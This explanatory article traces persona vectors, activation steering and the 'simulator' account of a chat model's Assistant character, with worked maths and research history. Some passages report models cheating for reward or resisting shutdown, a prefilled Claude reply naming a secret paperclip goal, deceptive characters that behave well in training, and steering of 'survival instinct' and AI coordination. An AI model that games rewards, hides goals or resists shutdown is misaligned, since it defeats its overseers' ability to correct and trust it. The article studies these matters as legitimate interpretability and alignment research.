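# Persona vectors and the monitoring of model personas at Anthropic and OpenAI

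## How a chat model gets an Assistant, and how its activations are read

Persona vectors are directions in a large language model's internal activity that correspond to character traits, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a method for finding them in August 2025 and proposed using them to monitor and correct a model's behaviour in conversation and during training. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, had reported related internal features two months earlier, and more work followed in 2026. Much of this research describes a chat model as playing a character called "the Assistant". It is not obvious that this description and the mathematics behind the vectors share a history.

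### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the whole text:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Pre-training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, so that it assigns as high a probability as possible to the documents in a very large collection. To generate text, the software picks a token from the network's predicted distribution over next tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

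A model at this stage, called a base model, does little except continue text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations and a note on the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

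People write most text, and mostly about people, so predicting text well requires some model of people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an Anthropic essay, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) illustrate this with a story that the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he sends a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks et al. call the characters that a model learns to enact in this way personas.

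A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. If a document is laid out as a dialogue between a human and an Assistant and stops where the Assistant is about to speak, the most likely continuation is a reply. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 prompt of this kind, by Askell and colleagues, that opened with fourteen conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully. The network is still predicting text, and the prompt only changes which text is probable.

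Developers have since standardised the layout. A chat template wraps each message in special markers that name its role, which is "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person's messages or "assistant" for the model's. In one of Lambert's examples, the system message is an instruction to answer in the style of a pirate, the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the sequence ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The network receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, then writes the assistant's turn until it produces the marker that closes it.

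Post-training then changes the weights so that the model writes these turns the way the developer wants. It usually begins with instruction fine-tuning, which applies the pre-training objective to example conversations but masks out the user's tokens, so the network learns to predict only the replies. An exercise that accompanies Lambert's book fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter base model this way. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and gets the role markers wrong. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and ends its answers cleanly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes later and works on whole responses. People choose between pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

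Anthropic has used related techniques to shape personality since Claude 3. In an interview that Lambert quotes, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, described how the model writes questions about a chosen trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait.

### The character, the system and the network

The name "Claude" can refer to several things, and the research depends on distinguishing them. The Assistant is the character whose turns the model writes. An AI assistant is the deployed system, which includes the network, the template, the standing instructions and the software around them. The network computes next-token probabilities, and it can compute them for a villain's lines in a novel as well as for the Assistant's turns.

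Marks and colleagues make these distinctions for a practical reason. They think it may be problematic to attribute beliefs or goals to a network but sensible to attribute them to a character, just as a reader can discuss what a fictional character wants without claiming that the page wants anything.

Chat models are engineered to complete turns under a label. The further claim is that the label stands for a character with fairly stable traits, drawn from the characters in the training text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) start from this claim in *The Assistant Axis*, writing that base models can play different characters and that post-training teaches them to play a particular one. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is an author of both works, so their agreement is not independent support for the claim. The distinction between character, system and network is useful whether or not one accepts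 the theory.

### Activations and the residual stream

Inside the network each token begins as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, roughly,

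$$h_{\text{next layer}} = h + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They compare it to a communication channel because all the layers communicate through it and it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

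Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes text. They change with every token, while the weights stay fixed unless the model is trained further. In research on personas, "the activation" usually means the residual stream at one layer. This is a vector with hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

Because the stream is additive, information in it persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A vector that an experimenter adds at one layer therefore carries through to every later layer, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) identifies this as the property that makes steering possible.

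### Four operations in two dimensions

The methods in this field rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as flattery corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving an activation in that direction strengthens the concept. The standard illustration comes from Word2vec, an early system for turning words into vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

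Suppose a network's activations had only two numbers each. We collect two flattering replies, with activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two plain ones, with activations (1, 3) and (3, 1). The flattering replies average (5, 6) and the plain ones (2, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the direction for flattery:

$$v = (5,6) - (2,2) = (3,4)$$

This calculation is called the difference of means, and a persona vector is a difference of means for a character trait. Real extractions average over far more responses. Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 responses for each role, discarded those that did not express the role, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of the rest. They also had to choose a layer. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers usually compute a candidate vector for each layer and token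 position, and often keep the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect on behaviour.

Projection turns the direction into a gauge. The length of v is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the projection of an activation h is the dot product of h and v divided by that length. For a new reply with activation (4, 3):

$$\frac{4\times 3 + 3\times 4}{5} = 4.8$$

The plain mean (2, 2) projects to 2.8 and the flattering mean (5, 6) to 7.8, so the new reply, at 4.8, is two fifths of the way from plain to flattering. An activation of (0, 6) would also project to 4.8, although it is a quite different point, because projection discards everything at right angles to v. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is most of the information.

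Steering uses the same vector to change the activation. At a chosen layer the experimenter replaces h with

$$h + a\,v$$

where a is a number that sets the strength. With a = 0.5, the activation (4, 3) becomes (5.5, 5) and its projection rises from 4.8 to 7.3, close to the flattering mean. With a = −0.4 it becomes (2.8, 1.4) and the projection falls to 2.8, the value for plain replies. The experimenter repeats the addition at each token the model generates and leaves the weights alone.

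The size of *a* is hard to interpret by itself, because activations are longer in larger models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore states strength as a fraction of the activation's length. In the example, h = (4, 3) has length 5 and the added vector 0.5v has length 2.5, so the strength is one half.

Later comparisons between vectors use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Our v = (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.96 with (4, 3) and 0 with (−4, 3).

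### Sparse autoencoders

A difference of means requires the researcher to name the trait in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions in the activations first and researchers name them afterwards. SAEs are needed because many concepts must share the residual stream, an arrangement called superposition. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer network, the earlier layers hold about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. An SAE is a second network that learns a dictionary of directions, many more of them than there are dimensions, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few entries. *SLAM* (2026) writes this as h ≈ W·φ(h), where W holds the dictionary and φ(h) lists how active each entry is, with most values at zero. In two dimensions, a dictionary might contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) then needs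 only the third entry, at strength 5, instead of both the first and second. Researchers work out what an entry, called a feature (or a latent at OpenAI), stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. Each feature has its own direction, so projection and steering work on it much as they do on v.

### Why a reading does not show a cause

A projection can track a behaviour closely without helping to produce it. In the example of the four replies, the second number is 7 and 5 for the flattering replies and 3 and 1 for the plain ones, so it could sort all four correctly on its own. But if that number measured only length, and the flattering replies happened to be longer, increasing it would make the model write longer replies without making them more flattering. The difference of means, (3, 4), would then mix flattery with length, and length would be the larger component.

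Careful design reduces such accidents. Lu and colleagues asked the model the same questions in its default state and in its other roles, which keeps differences in topic from affecting the vector, but an instruction to play a role can still change the length and vocabulary of responses, and much else, along with the trait. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, warns that linear probes (simple classifiers that read a concept off the activations) often pick up features that are not causally relevant. Researchers can conclude that a model uses a direction only if they show that the direction affects its output.

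Steering can test whether a vector causes the behavior it is associated with. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Persona vectors* (2025), reports that models steered with the "evil" vector began to talk about unethical acts and that models steered with the sycophancy vector flattered the user. Anthropic took this as evidence of cause and effect. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* sets a stricter standard for causal claims. Under that standard, researchers should choose the direction on one set of data and score it on another. A vector for Paris should make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a vector for Tokyo should do the reverse, and random vectors should do neither. The random vectors are needed as a control because a strong enough push in any direction may disturb what a model writes.

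Even a clean steering result shows only that adding the vector is enough to produce the behaviour. The model may produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism when nobody intervenes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also calls it unclear precisely why steering works. These limits matter less for monitoring, which needs only a correlation that holds up on new conversations, than for changing a model's character, which requires that the vector cause the behaviour.

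### Words and methods

Subtracting one mean from another, as above, gives the same vector whether a researcher calls it a persona, a style or a behaviour. A writer can also say a great deal about simulated characters without looking inside a network. A paper's terminology and method can therefore come from different sources.

It is unclear whether the laboratories took their talk of personas from the work on steering or from the simulator view, the forum writers' account of a language model as something that simulates characters without being one of them. The acknowledged sources point in different directions. Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea of the Assistant as a character as their own, and list predecessors including Andreas and the pseudonymous forum writer janus, both from 2022, and Shanahan and colleagues from 2023. Lambert traces the vectors from Word2vec through representation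 engineering, which extracted directions for concepts such as honesty, and mentions work on steering by Turner and colleagues. Anthropic said in its announcement only that the extraction technique built on "prior research in the field". These credits don't settle the question, because a shared phrase is weak evidence of a shared technique, and a citation to a steering paper does not explain why anyone would speak of "the Assistant".

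## 2021 to 2025: the Assistant described as a simulated character

Anthropic's researchers wrote about an assistant's persona in December 2021, nine months before a forum essay called language models "simulators". In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, the source of the fourteen sample conversations mentioned above, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted a general-purpose assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. They tried prompting first because it was the simplest method. They wrote that a model given a suitable prompt takes on "the style and persona implicit in the prompt". They meant this as a practical description of what prompts do, and the theory came later, mostly from other people.

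### Fourteen conversations

Two members of the team wrote the 4,600-word prompt ad hoc, before the team had tests to score it on. The assistant in it is always polite, helpful and accurate, but it never refuses a dangerous request or resists manipulation, because the writers included no examples of either. The prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. Larger models did better with the prompt than smaller ones on comparisons the team wrote, about fifty of which tested harmlessness. Askell and colleagues attributed the avoidance of harm to the "personality" that the prompt gave the model. The models extended the character's behaviour to situations that the examples didn't cover.

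The network writes the human's lines as well as the assistant's, which also complicated the team's toxicity measurements. A model left running past the end of the assistant's reply would write the human's next message, typically something like "Thanks! This looks great!" These messages lowered the toxicity scores by more than the prompt did. To measure the assistant alone, the team had to stop the models from producing the label that opens the human's turn.

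A long prompt uses up memory and computing time, so the team looked for a way to get the same behaviour without it. Their method, context distillation, trains a new model to predict text as the original model would if the prompt were there. With C for the prompt, p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the new one, the training minimises

$$L(\theta)=D_{KL}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

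which measures how far the new model's predictions for a text X are from the prompted model's predictions. This differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. A model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns that such lists are common, but does not expect its next document to begin with 64. Context distillation moves the effect of reading the prompt into the weights, so that the assistant's manner becomes the default. It lost a little on the way: people who compared the two versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues suggested that repeating the process might resemble giving a model a long-term memory or "pseudo-identity".

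They had no view on where a model's goals reside, and they doubted that prompting would be enough. One worry was that a prompted model would imitate an honest-seeming expert from its training data instead of being honest about itself. For instance, it might falsely imply that it could book a flight, because a human assistant in a training document could.

### Beliefs without a believer

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) explained why a text predictor should learn to model characters. People's beliefs, desires and intentions shape what they write, even when the text does not state them. Andreas argued that language models at the time sometimes inferred rough versions of these from the text so far, and that the inferences affected what the models wrote next. In one of his examples, GPT-3 gives a character named Pat beliefs that are not simply the model's own. Pat watches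 someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf together in a vacuum chamber. When the text describes Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 has Pat predict that they will fall at the same rate. When the text says Pat has never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 has Pat predict that the ball will land first, then explains why this is wrong.

Andreas described the origin of the training text in three steps. The world supplies an agent with beliefs B and desires D, the agent forms an intention I, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

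$$(B,D)\sim p_{\text{agent}},\qquad I\sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot\mid B,D),\qquad U\sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot\mid I)$$

The model is trained only on the text, U, so it learns an approximation of the overall distribution p(U), which blends everyone who might have written something. But the beginning of a text narrows down who could be writing it. Suppose a model is partway through a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are something, and the next word it samples is "sentient". To continue plausibly, it must now infer what else a person with that opinion would believe, even though almost nobody in the training data holds it.

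To show that this can happen, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten propositions from a single author, and trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) to predict them. The articles had no labels showing who wrote them.

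The articles the trained network generated fell into the same three groups: 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network from the average of the internal states that A-type articles produced, it wrote as an A-type author 89% of the time.

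This last step closely resembles the arithmetic behind persona vectors, although Andreas set the state to an average instead of adding the difference between two averages, and his network was tiny. His 2022 paper contains both the idea that a language model simulates agents and an experiment that controls the simulated agent through average activations, so the two lines of work that the laboratories later combined were already partly connected.

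He also pointed to an older result on real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One of its 4,096 neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and its value predicted positive or negative ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing that neuron at an extreme value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. The researchers could therefore both measure and change the reviewer's attitude, though an attitude is only a small part of a character.

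Andreas argues that the network as a whole is not an agent, and that beliefs and goals belong to the particular author it is modelling at the time. The encyclopedia model's articles contradict one another, so no single set of beliefs could be its own. He qualified the claim, and opened his paper with a case where GPT-3 failed to keep an author coherent. Its narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, yet her mother always made it for her as a child. Andreas put exactly three kinds of author into the toy experiment's data, so finding them again shows that a predictor can learn to represent its authors, but leaves open how neatly a large model does so with millions of them.

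### Simulators and simulacra

Three months earlier, the writer known as janus (2022) had taken a broader view in *Simulators*, a long post written while at the AI alignment company Conjecture. janus asked what kind of thing GPT is, using "GPT" for any transformer trained to predict the next token. AI safety writers had spent years sorting imagined AIs into types. *Janus' Simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the types with climate change. An agent wants to stop global warming and acts to do so. A genie sends an angry letter to the coal industry when told to, then waits for further instructions. An oracle answers questions about the best way to stop global warming.

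GPT can behave like any of these, depending on the prompt, and janus argued that it therefore belongs to none of them. It has no single goal across prompts. It does not aim for true answers either, because when a text imitates someone who is mistaken, the accurate prediction is false.

janus proposed to call the trained network a simulator and the things that appear in its text simulacra (in the singular, simulacrum). Conway's Game of Life shows the difference. It consists of a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about each cell's neighbours. Certain starting patterns produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid. The rule applies to every cell for ever, whereas the glider lasts only until something hits it, and nobody would say that the rule is trying to get to the corner. In a language model, the network plays the part of the rule, the text so far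 is the grid, and a character in the text is like the glider.

An ambitious villain in a story written by a network wants to win and may plan well. But stories often end with such a villain undone by an oversight, so the network may well write one. Winning is the villain's goal, and the network can just as easily write the defeat. A story can also contain several characters with opposed goals, and all of them disappear when the scene changes.

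The same distinction affects how to interpret a test result. The laws of physics govern everything a student does in an exam, but one student's failure does not show the limit of what those laws allow, because another student may pass. janus thought that people made this mistake with GPT-3 when they took a poor answer to one prompt as the limit of what the network could do. janus acknowledged that the comparison is inexact, because much of a language model's knowledge is in the network's weights rather than in the text.

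The claim that a language model is a "simulator" means that repeatedly sampling a token and adding it to the text runs a process forward in time, with the text as its state. It does not require the network to contain a working replica of the world that the text describes.

From this, janus concluded that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the model's own. The essay calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. The argument is that pre-training compares the model's predictions with existing text, and never feeds the model's own output back to it or judges that output by its consequences. Nothing therefore rewards the model for making its future inputs easier to predict, or for keeping itself switched on.

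In the essay "Simulators", janus objected to the blogger Gwern's description of GPT as an agent that cares only about playing roles. An agent that valued accurate prediction, janus argued, should prefer text that is easy to predict, try to improve itself and resist interruption. janus had seen no evidence of an agent behind the roles and thought the hypothesis unnecessary.

Andreas and janus agree that goals belong to the characters. Andreas described representations inside existing networks and tested for them, while janus reasoned from the training objective to what an ideal predictor would be and ran no experiments of that kind. janus's essay also covers much more than authors, since a simulator can produce weather and machinery as well as people. Its argument assumes that a network trained to predict does not acquire some other objective during training, an assumption janus stated but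 left open.

The emphasis on characters can also mislead about ability, because a description of the character may leave out much of what the network is doing. For example, a web page might list a large number followed by its two prime factors. The page's author only had to multiply two primes, but a model that reads the large number first must factor it to predict what follows, which is much harder. A perfect predictor would therefore need skills that none of the people it predicts have. janus made a similar point in rejecting the idea that GPT merely copies its demonstrators.

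*Simulators* came out shortly before ChatGPT, and janus was writing mainly about base models. Others then applied the idea to the assistants built from those models. Besides Shanahan and colleagues, Marks and colleagues name Hubinger and colleagues (2023) and Byrnes (2024) among those who discussed it next.

### A character with most of its traits missing

A base model has far more evidence about the speaker when it continues a speech by a well-known politician than it had about the first AI assistants. The 2021 prompt contained fourteen conversations in which the assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, but no information about what the assistant enjoyed, how it had come to be like this, or whether it would mind being switched off.

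The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist wrote about this gap in *the void*, an essay published in June 2025, two months before Anthropic announced persona vectors. Its central claim is that developers created the assistant as a badly underspecified character and that models have been filling in the rest, partly from what people write about language models. In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist suggested that most and perhaps all of the notable traits of current assistants either were chosen early on, possibly without much thought, or arose when models tried to supply details that nobody had specified.

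In nostalgebraist's view, describing the assistant to itself as a next-token predictor makes the gap worse. The description confuses the simulator (the network, which predicts tokens) with the simulacrum (the character it predicts). To write a character's next line, the network also needs a description of what the character is like. Calling the character something that predicts its own next line is circular, because that line depends on what the character is like.

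nostalgebraist wanted developers to write the character properly. They should tell it the truth, which is that it is an AI persona running on a language model, roughly as software runs on hardware, and that people created it deliberately. They should also stop treating character as separate from alignment. Anthropic used one process to shape Claude's character and another to make it helpful, honest and harmless, but nostalgebraist argued that a well-written Claude would be helpful because he was that kind of person. His refusals would then be easier to predict, as they are with someone whose character one knows.

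In *Simulators*, the prompt determines who a character is, and the character lasts only as long as the text. Here, the Assistant is a single character that persists across millions of conversations, and its developers are its authors whether or not they see themselves that way. Goals still belong to the character, but there may be some that no one chose.

The argument is an interpretation of how assistants behave, and one commenter on the essay proposed a good way to check part of it. Developers would train a model to play a real person, such as Abraham Lincoln, and score its answers for consistency with everything Lincoln wrote instead of against a list of desired qualities. A real person's writings come from one coherent source. If the resulting model lacked a fault that ordinary assistants have, that fault was probably caused by how developers had specified the assistant.

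A more consequential dispute concerns the text that fills the gap. If assistants take some of their traits from what people write about AI, then a large body of writing about treacherous AI might make them worse. Post-training seems strong enough to swamp any such effect. Whether it does can be put in terms of probability. For two possible characters, c₁ and c₂, and post-training data D:

$$\frac{P(c_1\mid D)}{P(c_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid c_1)}{P(D\mid c_2)}\times\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

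The last ratio compares how plausible the characters were after pre-training, and the ratio before it compares how well they fit the post-training data. If gloomy writing about AI makes a treacherous assistant four times as plausible as it would otherwise be, and a trustworthy one fits the post-training data a million times better, the factor of four hardly matters. But a treacherous assistant that behaved well throughout training would fit the data just as well as a trustworthy one, so after post-training it would still be four times as plausible as it would have been without the gloomy writing.

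A reader who defended nostalgebraist's *the void* argued that many characters, some of them deceptive, produce no bad output during training, and that the pre-training text influences which of these the model ends up with. The same reader thought the problem was less serious for Claude because Anthropic's researchers had put more thought into shaping a character. The argument is sound, but its importance depends on how often post-training fails to favor one of these characters over the others, and the argument includes no estimate of that.

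### Character or habits

A simpler account is that post-training may give the model a large collection of habits, each tied to a kind of prompt, without any character connecting them. The model might learn to apologise when corrected, decline to explain how to build a bomb, and put the answer in a list. Both this account and the simulated-character account explain why an assistant is polite in the situations it was trained on. They differ in how they explain cases where training one behaviour changes another.

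In the 2021 harmlessness result, models became less harmful even though the prompt contained no refusals. This fits the idea that the model simulates a character, since people who are polite and careful in fourteen conversations are seldom vicious in the fifteenth. It also fits the much weaker idea that polite text tends to be followed by polite text.

Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023) that is harder to explain by habit. The experimenters trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin speaking. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The training contained no German replies from which the model could have formed a habit, so it must have used the description of Pangolin to decide how Pangolin would talk. This shows that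 a model can work from a description when someone tells it to play a named character. An ordinary assistant, with no such instruction, could still be acting largely from habit.

Other evidence is less decisive. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reply with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, cut off just before the goal was named, and let the model finish. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the stock example of what a dangerous AI might pursue. They think it extremely unlikely that Anthropic's training encouraged this goal, and conclude that the network drew on familiar stories about AI. That is probably right, but the researchers had supplied a sentence that needed a secret goal to complete it, and any good predictor of text would tend to choose a well-known one. The result shows that the network can still draw on such stories, but it is much weaker evidence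 of what the Assistant wants when its thoughts aren't partly written for it.

The two accounts differ on how much the Assistant's representations should overlap with those the network uses for people in books and on forums. If post-training had built the Assistant from scratch, the two sets of representations could be unrelated. Marks and colleagues cite work showing that sparse-autoencoder features that respond to sycophantic or secretive humans in ordinary text also make the Assistant behave in those ways when researchers inject them. This is evidence against an Assistant built from scratch, but the Assistant could still be a collection of separate habits that reuse concepts the network already had, such as flattery. The stronger claim that the Assistant is one character requires that changing one of its traits also changes the others.

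The persona account is also harder to test because, for almost any two behaviours, somebody can imagine a person who shows both. If training a model on one behaviour produces the other, researchers can easily explain the result this way, but they could have explained a different result just as easily. An experiment is stronger evidence if the researchers say in advance what sort of person they expect the training to produce and which other behaviours should follow.

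### When the simulator starts to act

The main objection to this view is that chat models are no longer pure predictors. janus argued that a simulator has no goals of its own, on the premise that training never judges the model on the consequences of what it writes. That premise fails under reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own writing. janus described reinforcement learning as the method that produces agents by default, and listed its relation to simulators among the essay's open questions. Askell and colleagues similarly noted in 2021 that lessons from prompting might not carry over to models trained in other ways.

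*Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to janus's early work, gives the defenders' reply that developers still begin with a base model and that most of what a chatbot knows comes from predicting text. In its account, developers prompt the base model to simulate a chatbot and only then apply reinforcement learning, which fleshes out that existing persona and makes it the model's default identity.

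A standard piece of mathematics supports the reply up to a point. Developers often add a penalty to the reward for moving away from the starting model π₀. If r(y) is the score of a response y and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of training is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The trained model's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the score. Training can therefore make a response more or less likely, but it can't produce one that the starting model gave zero probability. This looks very much like choosing among characters the network could already play.

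How reassuring this is depends on the size of β. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, training makes the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. A weak penalty can therefore make responses that the starting model would almost never have written the normal ones, so calling this "selection" is little help in predicting what the trained model will do. Real training also stops before it reaches the ideal result, so the formula describes a tendency and doesn't guarantee how a particular chatbot will behave.

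The defenders are right about where the Assistant comes from, but that does not settle whether later training has added goals that don't belong to any character. One participant in the discussion of *the void* argued that it might have, because models sometimes cheat to get a reward or resist being shut down, even though the Assistant, if asked, says it would not resist. This difference between what the Assistant says and what models do might mean that the network has objectives outside the persona, a possibility that Marks and colleagues leave open. It might equally mean that the Assistant is a character that describes itself inaccurately, as people do.

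## 2023 to 2024: changing behaviour by adding vectors to activations

In August 2023, two years before Anthropic announced persona vectors, researchers changed what a language model wrote by adding the difference between two sets of activations to its residual stream. Over the following year, other researchers averaged over more examples to compute such vectors, used them to measure activations, removed them to test the effect, and found comparable directions inside Claude. This research was mainly about behaviours and concepts, and seldom about characters.

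### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, started with two words. They ran GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the prompt "Love" and then on the prompt "Hate", and recorded the activations entering a chosen layer *l*. The steering vector is the difference:

$$h_A^l = h^l(\text{Love}) - h^l(\text{Hate})$$

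They then gave the model an unrelated prompt, added *c* times this vector to the activations at the start of the prompt, and let the remaining layers run as usual. GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with an insult when the vector was absent, but with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when it was added.

Activation addition needs no training and only two short prompts, so researchers could try a new vector in minutes. To test the technique, they made a vector by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings". When they added it at the best layer, more than 90% of the completions contained words about weddings, against about 2% without steering. The vector also made GPT-2-XL better at predicting real sentences from documents about weddings, and left its predictions for other sentences about as good as before.

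Turner and colleagues tested whether adding a vector to activations merely acts like adding an extra word to the prompt. They used a vector for anger minus calm, which they normally added at layer 20. In its place, they added the difference between the two words' embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before any layer has processed them, at the same layer. The completions were barely angrier, so most of the original vector's effect came from what the earlier layers had computed from the words.

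They found good pairs of prompts by trial and error, and published some that failed. "Love" minus a blank prompt didn't work, although "Love" minus "Hate" had. A pair intended to make the model shout after every mention of a goose produced gibberish. For each successful vector, they printed the most compelling of three completions, so the examples are better evidence of what steering can do than of how often it works.

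A single pair is noisy because two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer. The vector is the average difference between the activations at that letter:

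$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,c_p,c_n)\in D}\big[a_L(p,c_p)-a_L(p,c_n)\big]$$

Here D is the set of pairs, p is the question, c_p and c_n are the two answer letters, and a_L gives the activation at layer L. Because both copies contain the same question, its topic cancels out. The difference between the letters A and B also cancels out if each letter marks the behaviour about equally often.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained with human feedback. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. For each behaviour, the table gives the average probability that the larger model assigned to the answer showing that behaviour, across 50 questions not used to make the vectors.

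| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

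Steering changed hallucination a lot in both directions. Adding the sycophancy vector and subtracting it both lowered sycophancy slightly, but the vector had a clear effect on free-form writing. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the 7B model called it a great idea with the vector added at strength 2, and advised a balanced diet with the vector subtracted.

GPT-4 scored such open-ended answers on how strongly they showed each behaviour. Adding the sycophancy vector at strength 1 raised the 7B model's average from 0.58 to 1.26, and adding the hallucination vector raised it from 3.28 to 3.84. When Panickssery and colleagues added the refusal vector at this strength, the refusal score stayed at 4.62, and the score for coordination with other AIs rose whether they added or subtracted its vector. These two results do not quite match their report that the scores moved in the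 intended direction for all seven behaviours.

They also extracted vectors from the base version of Llama 2 and added them to the chat version. These vectors still worked, especially between layers 10 and 15. The network evidently had usable directions for these behaviours before it was trained as an assistant, and that training left them largely in place. This agrees with the evidence Marks and colleagues cite against the idea that training builds the Assistant from scratch.

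### Reading a concept and controlling it

In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed in *Representation Engineering* that the same directions could be used to monitor and control a model. They distinguished concepts, such as truth or risk, from functions, such as lying or seeking power. To find a concept, they asked the model to consider how much of that concept a passage contained and recorded the activation at the last token. To find a function, they gave the model two opposing instructions and compared its activations as it processed the same response.

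They usually combined the differences using principal component analysis instead of a plain average. This analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Using one such direction, they could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the model had been told to be honest or dishonest in new examples.

Zou and colleagues' best-known result concerns TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat had an accuracy of 29.9% when they scored each option by its probability, and 69.8% when they scored it by projection on a truthfulness direction. They concluded that models often represent the correct answer internally but give a different one, which they called dishonesty.

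The same model scored 59.2% when asked to rate how truthful each answer was. Asking for ratings therefore accounts for about 29 of the 40 points in that gap, and reading the activations accounts for the other 11. In the 13B model, the direction did about as well as the ratings.

Honesty was harder to control than to read from the model's activations. Adding a fixed honesty vector raised the 7B model's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 31.0% to 34.1%, and a variant of activation addition reached 33.7%. A third method computed a new vector for every question from two runs, one with an instruction to answer truthfully and the other with an instruction to answer untruthfully. It reached 47.9% but needed more than three times the computation. Using the same vector for every input lost most of this gain.

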